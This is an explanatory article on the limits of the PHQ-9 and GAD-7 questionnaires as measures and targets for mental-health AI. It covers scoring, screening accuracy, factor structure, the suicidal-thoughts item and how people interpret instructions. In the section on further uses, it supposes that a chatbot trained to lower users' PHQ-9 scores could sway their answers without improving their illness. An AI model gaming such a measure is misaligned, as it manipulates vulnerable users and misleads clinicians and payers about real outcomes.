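# Limits of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 as Targets for Mental-Health AI

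## The two questionnaires and how AI developers use them

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) and the Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) are questionnaires on which people rate their own symptoms of depression and anxiety, respectively. Family doctors use them to identify patients who may need a fuller assessment, and researchers use them to describe how severe a group's symptoms are. Both are free, and most people can finish either one in a few minutes.

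Developers of mental-health AI have since found new uses for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. A company with a therapy chatbot can cite its users' falling PHQ-9 scores as evidence that the product helps, and a research group can train a model to estimate the score from a voice recording. Both uses rely on the questionnaires for more than the original studies were designed to show. The difference is easiest to see in the forms themselves and in those studies.

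### Items and scoring

Both forms cover the last two weeks. For each problem, the person marks one of four answers: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3).

| Item | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little interest or pleasure | Nervousness, feeling on edge |
| 2 | Low mood or hopelessness | Worry that the person cannot stop or control |
| 3 | Sleeping badly or too much | Too much worry about different things |
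| 4 | Tiredness | Trouble relaxing |
| 5 | Poor appetite or overeating | Restlessness |
| 6 | Feeling like a failure | Irritability |
| 7 | Trouble concentrating | Fear that something awful might happen |
| 8 | Unusual slowness or fidgeting | |
| 9 | Thoughts of death or self-harm | |

The total score is the sum of the answers, from 0 to 27 on the PHQ-9 and from 0 to 21 on the GAD-7. Every item has the same weight, so tiredness nearly every day adds as much as thoughts of death nearly every day. Respondents report how often each problem has bothered them, but not everyone interprets that instruction the same way. Some studies use the PHQ-8, which leaves out the ninth item.

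On both forms, a total of 5 to 9 is mild and 10 to 14 is moderate. On the GAD-7, 15 or more is severe, while the PHQ-9 splits that range into moderately severe (15 to 19) and severe (20 to 27). Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, gave two reasons for the PHQ-9 boundaries: clinicians can easily remember them, and other boundaries made no noticeable difference to how scores related to patients' functioning and use of health care. The bands are therefore a convention, and a patient whose total is at the edge of one can move into the next by changing one answer by one point.

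A further question below the items is about how difficult these problems have made it to work, manage at home or get along with people. The answer does not count toward the total. In Kroenke and colleagues' study of primary care patients, 24% of those in the moderate band and 57% of those in the severe band answered "very" or "extremely" difficult, so more than four in ten people in the severe band did not.

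A second way to score the PHQ-9 is to count symptoms instead of adding up points. This method follows the rules for major depression in the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-IV). A person meets the rules with at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. Thoughts of death count however rarely they occur. The two methods can disagree. A total of 10 can meet the rules if it comes from five symptoms at 2 points each, but not if it comes from one symptom at 2 points and eight at 1.

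### Origin and first tests

The PHQ-9 comes from PRIME-MD (Primary Care Evaluation of Mental Disorders), which helped doctors diagnose common psychiatric disorders in general practice. Its developers turned PRIME-MD into a three-page form that patients could complete themselves, and the PHQ-9 is the depression module of that form. The drug company Pfizer funded the work through an educational grant and held the copyright and the PRIME-MD trademark. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke and Spitzer (2002) disclosed that Pfizer and Eli Lilly supported Kroenke's research and that he sat on an Eli Lilly advisory board; Spitzer had no industry ties to disclose. Funding from companies that sell psychiatric drugs is a reason to want tests by other researchers, and many have tested the PHQ-9.

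Kroenke and colleagues described the PHQ-9 as a dual-purpose instrument whose nine items could both establish a diagnosis of a depressive disorder and grade its severity. Five years later, the same three researchers and Bernd Löwe introduced the GAD-7 in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006). They designed this brief scale to identify probable cases of generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and hard-to-control worry, and to assess how severe the symptoms were. The PHQ-9's items are the nine DSM-IV criteria for depression, whereas the researchers chose the GAD-7's items from 13 candidates, keeping the seven that correlated most strongly with the total of all 13.

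The 2001 study drew on 6,000 patients, half from eight primary care clinics and half from seven obstetrics and gynaecology clinics. Mental health professionals who had not seen the answers conducted diagnostic interviews by telephone with 580 of the primary care patients within 48 hours. They found major depression in 41 people. 88% of these people had scored 10 or more, and 88% of the people without major depression had scored below 10.

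At 15 primary care clinics, 2,739 patients filled in the GAD-7, and interviewers spoke to 965 of them within a week. Of those interviewed, 73 had generalised anxiety disorder. A cut-off of 10 correctly identified 89% of those 73 and correctly ruled out the disorder in 82% of the rest. Spitzer and colleagues chose that cut-off using the same 965 people on whom they reported its accuracy, which tends to make a cut-off look slightly more accurate than it is.

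Both papers also reported reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error. One way to estimate it is to give the questionnaire twice within a short time and compare the scores. For the PHQ-9, the correlation between the form patients filled in at the clinic and the same questions asked over the telephone was 0.84. For the GAD-7, the agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.83. On the usual assumptions, about five-sixths of the variation between patients was real and the rest was noise. Another common measure, Cronbach's alpha, indicates how closely a questionnaire's items correlate with one another on a single occasion. It was 0.89 for the PHQ-9 in primary care and 0.92 for the GAD-7.

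Reliability requires only that scores be repeatable. If every patient in a clinic understated their symptoms by the same amount each time, the scores would be reliable but wrong. Validity is the degree to which a score supports a particular use. Evidence that the PHQ-9 can find people with depression in a waiting room supports using it for that purpose, but does not by itself show that it is valid for other uses.

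### Why a positive screen is not a diagnosis

A cut-off's sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who score at or above it, and its specificity is the share of people without the disorder who score below it. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) provides the best current estimates for the PHQ-9. The study pooled the individual records of 44,503 participants in 100 studies, with public funding from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. A cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity and specificity of 85% when compared with semistructured interviews, the kind of interview closest to a clinician's own procedure.

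Suppose that 1,000 people fill in the PHQ-9 and that 100 of them have major depression, roughly the proportion in the pooled data.

| | Major depression | No major depression | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test correctly classifies 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it, but only 85 of the 220 people who screen positive (39%) have the disorder. People without the disorder outnumber those with it nine to one, so the 15% of them who are misclassified outnumber the people correctly identified as depressed. A low score is much more informative, since 98% of the people below the cut-off do not have major depression.

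The 39% depends on how common major depression is. Negeri and colleagues calculated that it would be 23% if 5% of people had major depression and 65% if 25% did. It also rises if people already known by their doctors to be depressed are excluded, as they would be in real screening. Specificity was then 89%, which would reduce the 135 false positives in the table to 99. Raising the cut-off to 15 increases specificity to 96%, but the questionnaire then misses nearly half of the people with major depression. A cut-off of 10 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues saw no clinical reason to prefer it on that basis alone.

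An accuracy figure for the PHQ-9 also means little unless the reader knows which diagnostic interview it was checked against. The sensitivity of the same cut-off fell to 64% against fully structured interviews, which a layperson reads out without clinical judgement, and was 74% against the MINI, a brief interview that is deliberately over-inclusive. The paper suggests that these interviews label too many people as depressed, which is plausible.

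Many people with false positive results are unwell in some other way. In the 2001 study, 103 of the 580 interviewed patients scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Of these, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. On the GAD-7, 29% of the people at or above the cut-off had generalised anxiety disorder. The diagnosis requires six months of symptoms, but the form asks about only two weeks, and a third of the high scorers had been anxious for less than six months. A high score may also reflect a different anxiety disorder. In the scoring notes on its GAD-7 form, Dartmouth-Hitchcock (2021), a US health system, gives the questionnaire's sensitivity for panic disorder as 74% and recommends further evaluation for scores of 10 or more.

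*Screening for Depression* (Hirschtritt and Kroenke, 2017) describes a 57-year-old man with a history of major depression whose husband had recently died and whose PHQ-9 score was 16. Of the four interpretations offered to the reader, the correct one is that he has depressive symptoms of at least moderate severity. The score does not establish major depressive disorder or a long-lasting milder depression, and it does not rule out bipolar disorder. A doctor still has to ask about past periods of mania, because the PHQ-9 does not screen for bipolar disorder and people with that condition can score just as high. The original PHQ-9 paper likewise calls for the clinician to rule out physical illness, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making a diagnosis.

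Accurate screening does not guarantee a benefit to patients. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one trial that had randomly assigned people to screening or no screening and used the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 to identify possible cases. Its participants had recently had acute heart disease, and it found no benefit from screening. Because only 7% of participants screened positive, the trial was too small to settle whether screening helps.

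### Four further uses

AI developers usually use the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 for something other than screening. The score may be a label for a model to predict, a reward for a system to increase, the outcome measure in a trial, or a condition for payment. In each case, the score is a measurable proxy for the outcome that matters, a person's mental health. Validity for screening does not establish validity for these uses, because each depends on something that the screening studies did not examine.

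A training label is the value that a predictive model learns to reproduce, such as a speaker's PHQ-9 total or whether that total reaches 10. At best, the model can reproduce the questionnaire's result. A model that did so perfectly for the 1,000 people in the table would flag 220 of them, including 135 without major depression, and miss 15 people who have it. Better modelling cannot remove these errors, because they are in the labels. This objection applies to developers who claim to detect depression, but not to those who claim only to estimate the score.

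In principle, a developer could train a chatbot by trial and error to increase a reward, a number that rises whenever a user's PHQ-9 score falls. Under Goodhart's law, however, a proxy tends to become a worse guide to the outcome once it is made a target. Scores and health normally move together because people who feel better report fewer symptoms. But a system trained to lower scores will use any method that works, and because a chatbot talks to the person who fills in the form, it could change the answers without improving the illness. The 2001 and 2006 interviews cannot show how well the questionnaires measure health under such pressure, because neither study tried to change anyone's score.

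Using the questionnaires as an outcome measure, the measurement used in a trial to judge whether a treatment worked, is closer to what their developers intended. The score must then track real change in a person over time, but the accuracy figures come from comparing a form with an interview once. Kroenke and colleagues named this as the major limitation of their study. They suggested counting a patient as clinically improved when the score had halved and was below 10, but said any such threshold needed testing. Spitzer and colleagues also left the GAD-7's responsiveness to treatment for later work. Some of that work has since appeared, and by 2017 Hirschtritt and Kroenke listed sensitivity to treatment-related change among the PHQ-9's advantages.

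A trial also needs participants in its different arms to answer in the same way, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference in health. Chatbot trials often cannot assume this, because participants know whether they have a chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases* reports a randomised trial that measured depression with the PHQ-9. It supports that choice with earlier evidence of the questionnaire's reliability and validity, and with alphas of 0.87 to 0.91 in the trial's own data. High alphas show that answers to the items were correlated, but they would be much the same if participants with the chatbot had become more inclined to give cheerful answers to all nine items.

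Since July 2026, a US Medicare programme has tied payment to PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, which gives clinics and companies a financial interest in the results. A provider paid this way may influence whom it enrols, when it hands out the form and who returns it, and can do so without anyone giving a false answer. If it enrols people in their worst fortnight, many scores will fall by the next measurement because bad fortnights tend to pass, with or without treatment.

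## What a total score includes and leaves out

Two people can answer the PHQ-9 in entirely different ways and receive the same total. Its nine items have four possible answers each, which allows 262,144 patterns of answers, and 18,351 of these add up to 10, the usual cut-off. On the GAD-7, 2,128 of the 16,384 possible patterns add up to 10. How much this matters depends on how much people with the same total differ from one another.

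### What adding the items assumes

Adding up symptoms makes sense if depression is a single condition and its symptoms are interchangeable signs of it. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, argue that neither assumption holds. By their count, the diagnostic rules for major depression allow roughly 1,000 combinations of symptoms, some of which have no symptom in common. Two people can also report entirely different symptoms on the PHQ-9, as these two invented people do.

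| PHQ-9 item | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 0 | 1 |
| Low mood or hopelessness | 0 | 3 |
| Sleeping badly or too much | 3 | 0 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 0 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 2 | 0 |
| Feeling like a failure | 0 | 3 |
| Trouble concentrating | 2 | 0 |
| Unusual slowness or fidgeting | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

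Person A might be working night shifts or looking after a newborn. Person B feels hopeless and thinks about death or self-harm nearly every day, and needs to talk to a clinician soon. A model trained on PHQ-9 totals would receive the same label for both. Counting symptoms by the diagnostic rules would not identify Person B as the more urgent case either. Both fall short of the required five symptoms on more than half the days, and Person A comes closer, with four to Person B's three.

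There is also evidence that equal scores on different items do not reflect equal impairment. Fried and Nesse describe a study of 3,703 depressed outpatients that compared how strongly each symptom was related to impaired functioning. Of the variation in impairment that the symptoms explained, sad mood accounted for 20.9% and oversleeping for 0.9%. Loss of interest had a large effect on social activities, while fatigue most impaired home management. Fried and Nesse add that these results need to be confirmed in other samples.

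In *PHQ-9, Life Impact, and Breadth of Symptomatic Experience*, Newson, Parameshwaran and Thiagarajan tested whether the PHQ-9's point values match how much symptoms affect people's lives. They had 5,750 people complete it online alongside the Mental Health Quotient, on which people rate the effect of each problem on their lives. For sleep and concentration, a rating of 1 meant a real challenge to functioning and 5 meant roughly "OK". People who reported sleep problems nearly every day rated their sleep 2.7 on average, while those who reported trouble concentrating nearly every day rated their concentration 4.0. Both answers add 3 points to the PHQ-9 total. Individual ratings varied widely around these averages.

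Only 47.7% of the people with PHQ-9 totals in the severe band also counted as severe under the strictest of three thresholds for life impact. Some caution is warranted because the researchers work for Sapien Labs, which runs the comparison questionnaire. They also chose the thresholds themselves and recruited participants through Facebook and Google advertisements. However, the PHQ-9's original study found a similar result using its unscored question about difficulty.

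Symptoms can also cause one another. Insomnia leads to fatigue, poor concentration and low mood, and the PHQ-9 has a separate item for each. All 10 of Person A's points could therefore come from lost sleep, and a few weeks of good sleep would then remove most of them. The improvement would be real, but the lower total would be weak evidence of how well a treatment for depression works.

### Whether the items measure one thing

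If a single condition produced all the answers, one underlying variable should explain why the items correlate. Factor analysis tests this by estimating how many such variables, called factors, it takes to explain the correlations. *On dimensionality, measurement invariance, and suitability of sum scores* (Stochl, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applied factor analysis and several related methods to answers from 22,362 people receiving psychological therapy in England, who completed both questionnaires at each session.

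The PHQ-9 items fell into three factors. One covered interest, hopelessness, failure and thoughts of death, another covered sleep, tiredness and appetite, and the third covered concentration and movement. The GAD-7 items fell into two, one for nervousness, worry and fear and one for restlessness, irritability and trouble relaxing. So neither questionnaire strictly measures one thing, but the factors were highly correlated, at around 0.8 on the PHQ-9 and 0.73 on the GAD-7. A general factor common to all the items accounted for 79% to 86% of the variation in PHQ-9 totals and 76% to 85% in GAD-7 totals, depending on the session.

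Stochl and colleagues concluded that the totals are acceptable measures of severity. One of those colleagues, Fried, had co-written the 2015 critique, so the conclusion did not come only from supporters of the scale. Stochl disclosed consultancy work for IESO Digital Health.

*Is the PHQ-9 a Unidimensional Measure of Depression?*, by Bianchi, Verkuilen and colleagues (2022), makes a stronger claim for the total score. Across 58,272 participants in seven countries, the general factor accounted for more than 90% of the variation, and the total score ranked people correctly on that factor. Kroenke, one of the PHQ-9's developers, is a co-author, but the English data support the same conclusion.

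The remaining variation matters more for one person's score than for the average of several hundred people, where much of it cancels out. PHQ-9 totals in the English sample had a standard deviation of 6.3 points at the first session. If a fifth of the variance comes from something other than the general factor, a person's total will typically differ by almost 3 points from the value that this factor alone would give. Some of that gap is measurement error, and some is the person's particular mix of symptoms.

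Tracking change also requires the items to relate to the underlying condition in the same way each time. Stochl and colleagues found that the items in both questionnaires did so across ten therapy sessions. Fried had earlier tested four other depression scales in two studies with 3,509 participants, and reported in *depression scales are not unidimensional or measurement invariant* that none met this requirement. The factors behind those scales changed as people became less depressed.

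*Factor structure and measurement invariance across various demographic groups and over time* found that the PHQ-9's factor structure stayed stable over three months of treatment in Spanish primary care, but it cites studies of people with spinal cord injuries in which the structure was unstable. Stability in therapy patients is therefore weak evidence of stability in patients with serious physical conditions. The stability test also cannot rule out a general shift towards more cheerful answers, which could look just like an improvement in health.

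A strong general factor shows that the answers rise and fall together, but not why. The reason might be depression, or a more general distress that also raises anxiety scores. In *Factor structure, measurement invariance, and concurrent validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, Brattmyr, Lindberg and colleagues (2022) studied 831 Norwegian psychiatric outpatients and found that the bodily factors of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 were hard to tell apart. One possible reason is that restlessness counts toward both scores, along with fidgeting on the PHQ-9. A product that lowers both scores has therefore not necessarily treated two separate conditions.

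### Opposite symptoms and physical illness

Three PHQ-9 items combine opposites: sleeping badly or too much, poor appetite or overeating, and unusual slowness or fidgeting. The diagnostic manual pairs these symptoms the same way, but the pairing means that an item's score can't show a change from one extreme to the other. A patient who could not sleep in March and cannot stay awake in May scores 3 on the sleep item both times.

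Opposite symptoms that share a PHQ-9 item can also have different consequences. In the outpatient study that Fried and Nesse describe, slowed movement impaired functioning four times as much as agitation did. They also cite a meta-analysis in which insomnia was related to suicidal behaviour and oversleeping was not. Even if a model predicted someone's PHQ-9 answers perfectly, a clinician could not tell from them which problem the person has.

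Physical illness can also raise the total. Disturbed sleep, tiredness, poor appetite, trouble concentrating and slowed movement all have causes other than depression, and these five items can contribute up to 15 points. Someone recovering from major surgery could therefore reach the moderately severe band while reporting no low mood, loss of interest, sense of failure or thoughts of death. Fried and Nesse warn that fatigue from medical conditions can artificially increase depression rates among people with those conditions. This especially matters for a product that serves people with chronic diseases, because better control of the disease could lower PHQ-9 scores without any change in depression.

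Antidepressants can worsen some of the symptoms that the PHQ-9 measures. Fried and Nesse list appetite, sleep, movement, fatigue and concentration problems among the drugs' common side effects. If a drug takes 4 points off a patient's mood, interest and self-worth items but adds 4 points through insomnia and tiredness, the total stays the same. Only the separate item scores show which symptoms improved and which got worse.

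### Thoughts of death and self-harm

The ninth item measures how often a person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves in some way. This combines at least two experiences. A person with a painful illness may often think that death would be a relief without intending to end their life, while another may think about self-injury without wanting to die. Because the answer scale measures frequency, one day of acute danger can score lower than two weeks of passing thoughts. The item also leaves out intention, plans, access to means and past attempts, which a clinician needs to know to judge the danger.

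The question about suicidal thoughts is useful mainly because it raises the subject with everyone who fills in the form. The answers also carry information. In Newson and colleagues' survey, people who chose "nearly every day" gave suicidal thoughts an average life-impact rating of 7.1 out of 9, compared with 1.6 for people who chose "not at all". (Higher ratings meant worse problems here, unlike for sleep and concentration.) This shows that people answered two similar questions consistently in one sitting, but not how well the item predicts a suicide attempt. A person who hides suicidal thoughts could also hide them on both questions.

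People may conceal suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. *An anthropological critique of psychiatric rating scales* (Armstrong and Byrom, 2024) cites two interview-based studies in which people under-reported suicidal thoughts and self-harm on the questionnaire. An answer of "not at all" therefore doesn't prove that a person is safe, and any answer above zero is a reason for someone to ask more. A single question is also a weak basis for measurement. Fried and Nesse suggest the Inventory of Depression and Anxiety Symptoms, which has six items on suicidal tendencies, as an example of a more reliable approach.

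Adding item 9 to the other items makes it even less useful, because it can contribute at most 3 of the 27 points. Suppose a person begins treatment with a total of 18 and no thoughts of death or self-harm. Over two months, better sleep, appetite and concentration bring the other eight items down to 7 points, while item 9 rises from 0 to 2. The new total of 9 is half the original and below 10, so the person meets the PHQ-9 developers' suggested definition of clinical improvement, despite now having thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days.

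Total scores can also hide differences in symptoms within a group. Fried and Nesse describe a study of medical residents, doctors in postgraduate training, whose total scores suggested that women were at greater risk of depression during residency. On individual symptoms, women were more prone to increases in fatigue and in sleep, appetite and concentration problems, but men were more likely to develop suicidal thoughts under stress. A hospital that used total scores to decide whom to support could have overlooked this risk in men.

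Studies that use the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's item 9 on suicidal thoughts, avoid having to respond to positive answers to that item, but they also can't detect suicidal thoughts that it would have revealed. When a product talks to distressed people, a fall in their PHQ-8 scores is therefore no evidence about suicidal thoughts. A developer who uses the PHQ-9 should report item 9 separately and have someone act on a positive answer when it comes in, regardless of the total score.

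### What patients want from treatment

*Identifying outcomes for depression that matter to patients* (Chevance, Ravaud and colleagues, 2020) put four open-ended questions about expectations for treatment to 1,912 people with a history of depression, 464 informal carers and 627 health professionals. The participants came from 52 countries and gave 8,183 answers. The researchers sorted these into 80 outcomes, 64 concerning symptoms and 16 concerning functioning. Among the participants, 18% mentioned social isolation, 17% mental pain and 13% motivation.

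Several members of that team later worked on *Heterogeneity of outcome measures in depression trials* (Veal, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024), in which three people with experience of depression compared each item of the ten most-used self-report measures with the 80 outcomes. The PHQ-9 covered 21 of the 64 symptoms and one of the 16 aspects of functioning. The GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, unsurprisingly covered the fewest outcomes of the ten. None of the measures covered mental pain.

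Low coverage is partly a result of using a short form, and the PHQ-9 covers 22 outcomes with nine items only because many of them combine several problems. The longer Beck Depression Inventory-II covered 31. The 80 outcomes are also not equally important. Veal and colleagues caution that the original survey aimed to find as many outcomes as possible, so the number of people who mentioned an outcome does not show how important it is. But that does not explain why functioning is almost absent, when a fifth of the listed outcomes concern it.

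Patients and their doctors also differ over what counts as recovery. Zimmerman and colleagues (2006), in *How should remission from depression be defined?*, asked 535 psychiatric outpatients with major depression to rate 16 possible signs of remission. The three that patients most often called very important were positive mental health (such as optimism and self-confidence), a return to their usual self, and a return to their usual level of functioning. Patients chose the absence of symptoms almost as often, so the study doesn't support dropping symptoms as an outcome, but it suggests that many patients would consider a low symptom score an incomplete result.

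*What is important in being cured from depression?* (Demyttenaere and colleagues) compared physicians and patients directly and found that physicians focused on relieving depressive symptoms and patients on regaining positive feelings. The PHQ-9 item closest to positive feelings is the first, which covers loss of interest or pleasure. But someone can stop being bothered by that loss without feeling joy, hope or confidence.

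A PHQ-9 total of 0 means that none of nine problems bothered the person during the past two weeks. It doesn't show whether they have returned to work, have anyone to talk to or find their life meaningful. The unscored question about difficulty at work, at home and with other people covers some of this, but Armstrong and Byrom report that it is now left out in routine use. That omission is strange, because in the original research the question predicted well whether a clinician would diagnose a disorder.

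The PHQ-9 also leaves out some symptoms. Patients in an interview study cited by Armstrong and Byrom said it lacked questions about libido, irritation, changing moods and a sense of emptiness, though the GAD-7 does ask about irritability. *Mood Instability and Irritability as Core Symptoms of Major Depression* gives statistical support for two of these complaints. It found that the nine diagnostic symptoms of depression do not form a single dimension, and that a more consistent set would add irritability and unstable mood and drop fatigue, appetite change, worthlessness and changes in movement. This shorter set is not a ready-made replacement for the PHQ-9, because the study examined diagnostic criteria rather than PHQ-9 scores and the set had lower reliability.

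### One scale for everyone

Armstrong and Byrom, an anthropologist and a psychologist who have both filled in such scales as patients, object to missing items and also argue that a fixed list of symptoms presents one culture's way of describing distress as if it were universal. They cite anthropological fieldwork showing that people in different societies understand and experience distress differently. The items also leave out the circumstances behind a feeling. For example, someone completing the PHQ-9 reports hopelessness about a career as a problem and rates how often it bothered them over a fortnight, even though it may be a reason to change jobs.

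They also argue that a scale can change the people who use it. They borrow the term "value capture" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who gives the example of someone who takes up exercise for health, rest and time outdoors and ends up pursuing 10,000 steps a day. Similarly, a patient may come to trust the score over their own sense of how they are. Byrom writes that this happened to her. At her worst she cried for most of the day, but she felt "sad, unsettled, unable to cope and lost", which did not seem to her to match the questionnaire's "down, depressed, or hopeless". She also remained intensely interested in her work. The questionnaire allowed her to tell herself that she was not depressed and did not need help.

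Two personal accounts cannot show how often this happens, and Armstrong and Byrom acknowledge that their argument is partly speculative. They accept that the PHQ-9 usually agrees with a longer diagnostic interview, at least in rich Western countries. They also quote an anthropologist with bipolar disorder who found that scales helped make private moods shareable. Their case is strongest on the questionnaire's origins, because its items came from a diagnostic manual and its developers published almost nothing about how they consulted patients on the wording.

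The cultural objection can be partly tested. Bianchi and colleagues found that the PHQ-9's items worked similarly in five languages, and *Are the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 Suitable for Use in India?* found the PHQ-9 comparable there across sexes, age groups and levels of education. *Measurement invariance of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 across males and females* reached the same result for men and women among more than 165,000 people seeking treatment, although the fit of its statistical model was barely acceptable. These findings are good reasons to think group comparisons are often fair. But such studies can only examine the questions on the form. If people in some community express distress in a way that no item describes, the nine items could work consistently across groups and still not detect it.

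The main argument for keeping the questionnaires is that they let people compare results. Veal and colleagues found 388 different measures in 450 depression trials, and only 40% of the trials used the most common one, a clinician's rating scale. Researchers cannot easily combine results when each team measures something different. The best estimate of the PHQ-9's accuracy was possible because 100 studies had used the same nine questions. This is why Wellcome, a large research funder, now expects depression researchers to include the PHQ-9. If every chatbot company designed its own questionnaire, buyers could not compare the products, and each company could choose the questions on which its product did best.

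Fried and Nesse concede that totals also have a statistical advantage. A single item is noisy, and summing several correlated items reduces the noise. The total is a reasonable choice for comparing the average severity of two large groups, and evidence from Stochl and colleagues and from Bianchi and colleagues supports this use.

Studies can report more than the total. Veal and colleagues recommend keeping widely used measures and adding others that cover what patients care about, until researchers, clinicians and patients agree on a standard set. Reporting the score for each item is even easier, because anyone who has a total already has the answers behind it. *Symptom heterogeneity in students with mild to severe depression symptomatology* describes a trial of internet-based therapy in which concentration, guilt and tiredness improved most, while appetite and changes in movement improved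 least. If a chatbot trial published the same breakdown, readers could see whether its users had become less hopeless or were mostly sleeping better.

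## How people arrive at their answers

People filling in the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 report how often, over the past two weeks, they have "been bothered by any of the following problems". For each problem, they decide what counts, think back over the two weeks, and choose one of four answers. People differ in how they do this, and the same person can do it differently at different times. Any of these steps can introduce a reporting change, which is a change in how someone answers without a matching change in their condition.

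### Reading the instruction

The instruction mixes frequency ("how often") with distress ("bothered"), while the four answer options cover only frequency. The two usually go together, since most people who feel hopeless every day are bothered by it. But someone on holiday might sleep until noon all week and enjoy it. In Mittan (2025), *Confused by the doctor's questionnaire?*, the psychologist Zachary Cohen gives the example of a person whose appetite has fallen, as intended, on the weight-loss drug Ozempic. If they took the instruction literally, both people would have to answer "not at all".

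In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, published in December 2025, Panayiotou, Razum, Cohen and colleagues tested how people handle such cases. They surveyed 503 people from the general US population, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 349 people in a clinical study whose PHQ-8 scores were 10 or more. After filling in the PHQ-8, participants imagined they had overslept nearly every day for a week but were comfortable with it. They then answered the item on sleeping too much, for which the correct answer was 0. Next, they reported how they had answered the real questionnaire and how they would answer it in future.

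| | General sample | Clinical sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversleeping scenario** | | |
| Answered 0, as instructed | 54.7% | 15.5% |
| Answered 3 (nearly every day) | 40.0% | 75.1% |
| **Basis of their own earlier answers** | | |
| How often the problem bothered them | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| How often they had the problem | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Both | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| **Basis of future answers** | | |
| How often the problem bothered them | 22.3% | 9.9% |
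| How often they had the problem | 37.8% | 35.4% |
| Both | 40.0% | 54.7% |

Panayiotou and colleagues count "both" as a misreading, which seems too strict. Someone who reports how often a problem bothered them has considered frequency and distress, so they could reasonably choose "both". The 11.7% therefore probably underestimates how many clinical participants followed the instruction. In the oversleeping scenario, which avoids this ambiguity, only 15.5% of clinical participants followed it. However, that scenario tests a case where frequency and distress conflict, and happy oversleeping may be rare among people with depression.

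How people read the instruction made no detectable difference to their PHQ-8 totals in either sample after adjustment for age and gender, so the survey does not show that misreading raises or lowers scores. The evidence of harm is indirect. In the clinical sample, people who answered by frequency scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on a second depression questionnaire than people who considered both frequency and bother. The correlations between matching items on the two questionnaires also differed between people who answered by frequency and people who answered by bother, but those correlations are imprecise because only 40 clinical participants were in the "bothered" group.

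Panayiotou and colleagues call for replication in other languages and settings, and with the original form. They used adapted versions that split items such as "poor appetite or overeating" in two, and the general sample's version covered one week instead of two. They also suggest that cognitive difficulties may explain why the clinical sample did worse. Because the two samples were recruited differently and completed slightly different forms, the gap between 54.7% and 15.5% can't be attributed to depression alone.

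Clinicians and patients may also interpret a score differently. Agrawal, McAuliffe and colleagues (2026) asked 1,408 outpatients in the Milwaukee area how they had just filled in the PHQ-9. 28.6% said they had answered by the frequency of their symptoms, 10.7% by severity and 60.7% by a combination of the two. Among 87 clinicians recruited from a national mailing list, 79.3% interpreted the scores as severity. If a patient has mild symptoms every day, a clinician who reads the score as severity could conclude that the depression is severe and offer unnecessary treatment.

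Agrawal and colleagues interpret the PHQ-9's wording as a measure of frequency, but Panayiotou and colleagues count that interpretation as wrong. Since researchers disagree about the instruction, patients can hardly be expected to agree on it. The share of patients who answered by severity alone also varied by clinic, from 6% to 28% among clinics with at least 50 respondents. The researchers had no data to explain this variation, but staff may have introduced the form differently.

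### Changing the explanation

A randomised trial by Young and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2026, tested whether a different explanation changes the scores. The medical reference service epocrates summarises it in *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026). The participants were 200 US adults with depression or anxiety. They qualified by reporting that a licensed provider had diagnosed or treated them in the past year, according to UC Irvine's trial listing, *Effects of Emphasizing Instructions on Mental Health Questionnaires*.

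Everyone answered both questionnaires twice during one telephone call. In the intervention group, interviewers stressed the word "bothered" before the second round and explained that a symptom should count only if it was bothersome, not merely present. The control group heard the standard instructions both times.

In the intervention group, scores fell by an average of 2.6 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.2 on the GAD-7. They changed little in the control group, and the difference between the groups was about 2.6 points on each questionnaire. PHQ-9 scores fell by more than 20% for half of the intervention group and 9% of the control group. GAD-7 scores fell by that much for 65% and 16%, respectively. More than half of the intervention group moved into a milder severity band, compared with 12% to 15% of the control group. No one received treatment between the two rounds, and Young and colleagues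 attribute the changes to how people reported their symptoms.

The synopsis's title attributes the result to one word, but the interviewers also explained that word, and the trial can't separate the effect of the word from that of the explanation. Some participants may have taken the explanation as a hint that their first answers were too high. The copy of the registry record on the trial-listing website Syfrah (2025) lists only the participants as blinded, so the interviewers presumably knew which group each person was in and could have conveyed what they expected. Part of the 2.6 points may therefore come from participants trying to give the expected answer rather than understanding the question better.

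The second set of answers may still have followed the instruction more closely. If someone had first counted a harmless lie-in as a symptom, leaving it out was a correction. The error comes from comparing scores collected under different explanations. Suppose a clinic uses the ordinary form at the first visit, and eight weeks later patients complete it in an app that explains "bothered". If the effect were the same as in the trial, the average PHQ-9 score would fall by about 2.6 points even if the treatment did nothing. A control group would reveal this only if it received the same explanations at the same times. A chatbot that discusses symptoms with its users could also change how they read the form, even if it wasn't designed to.

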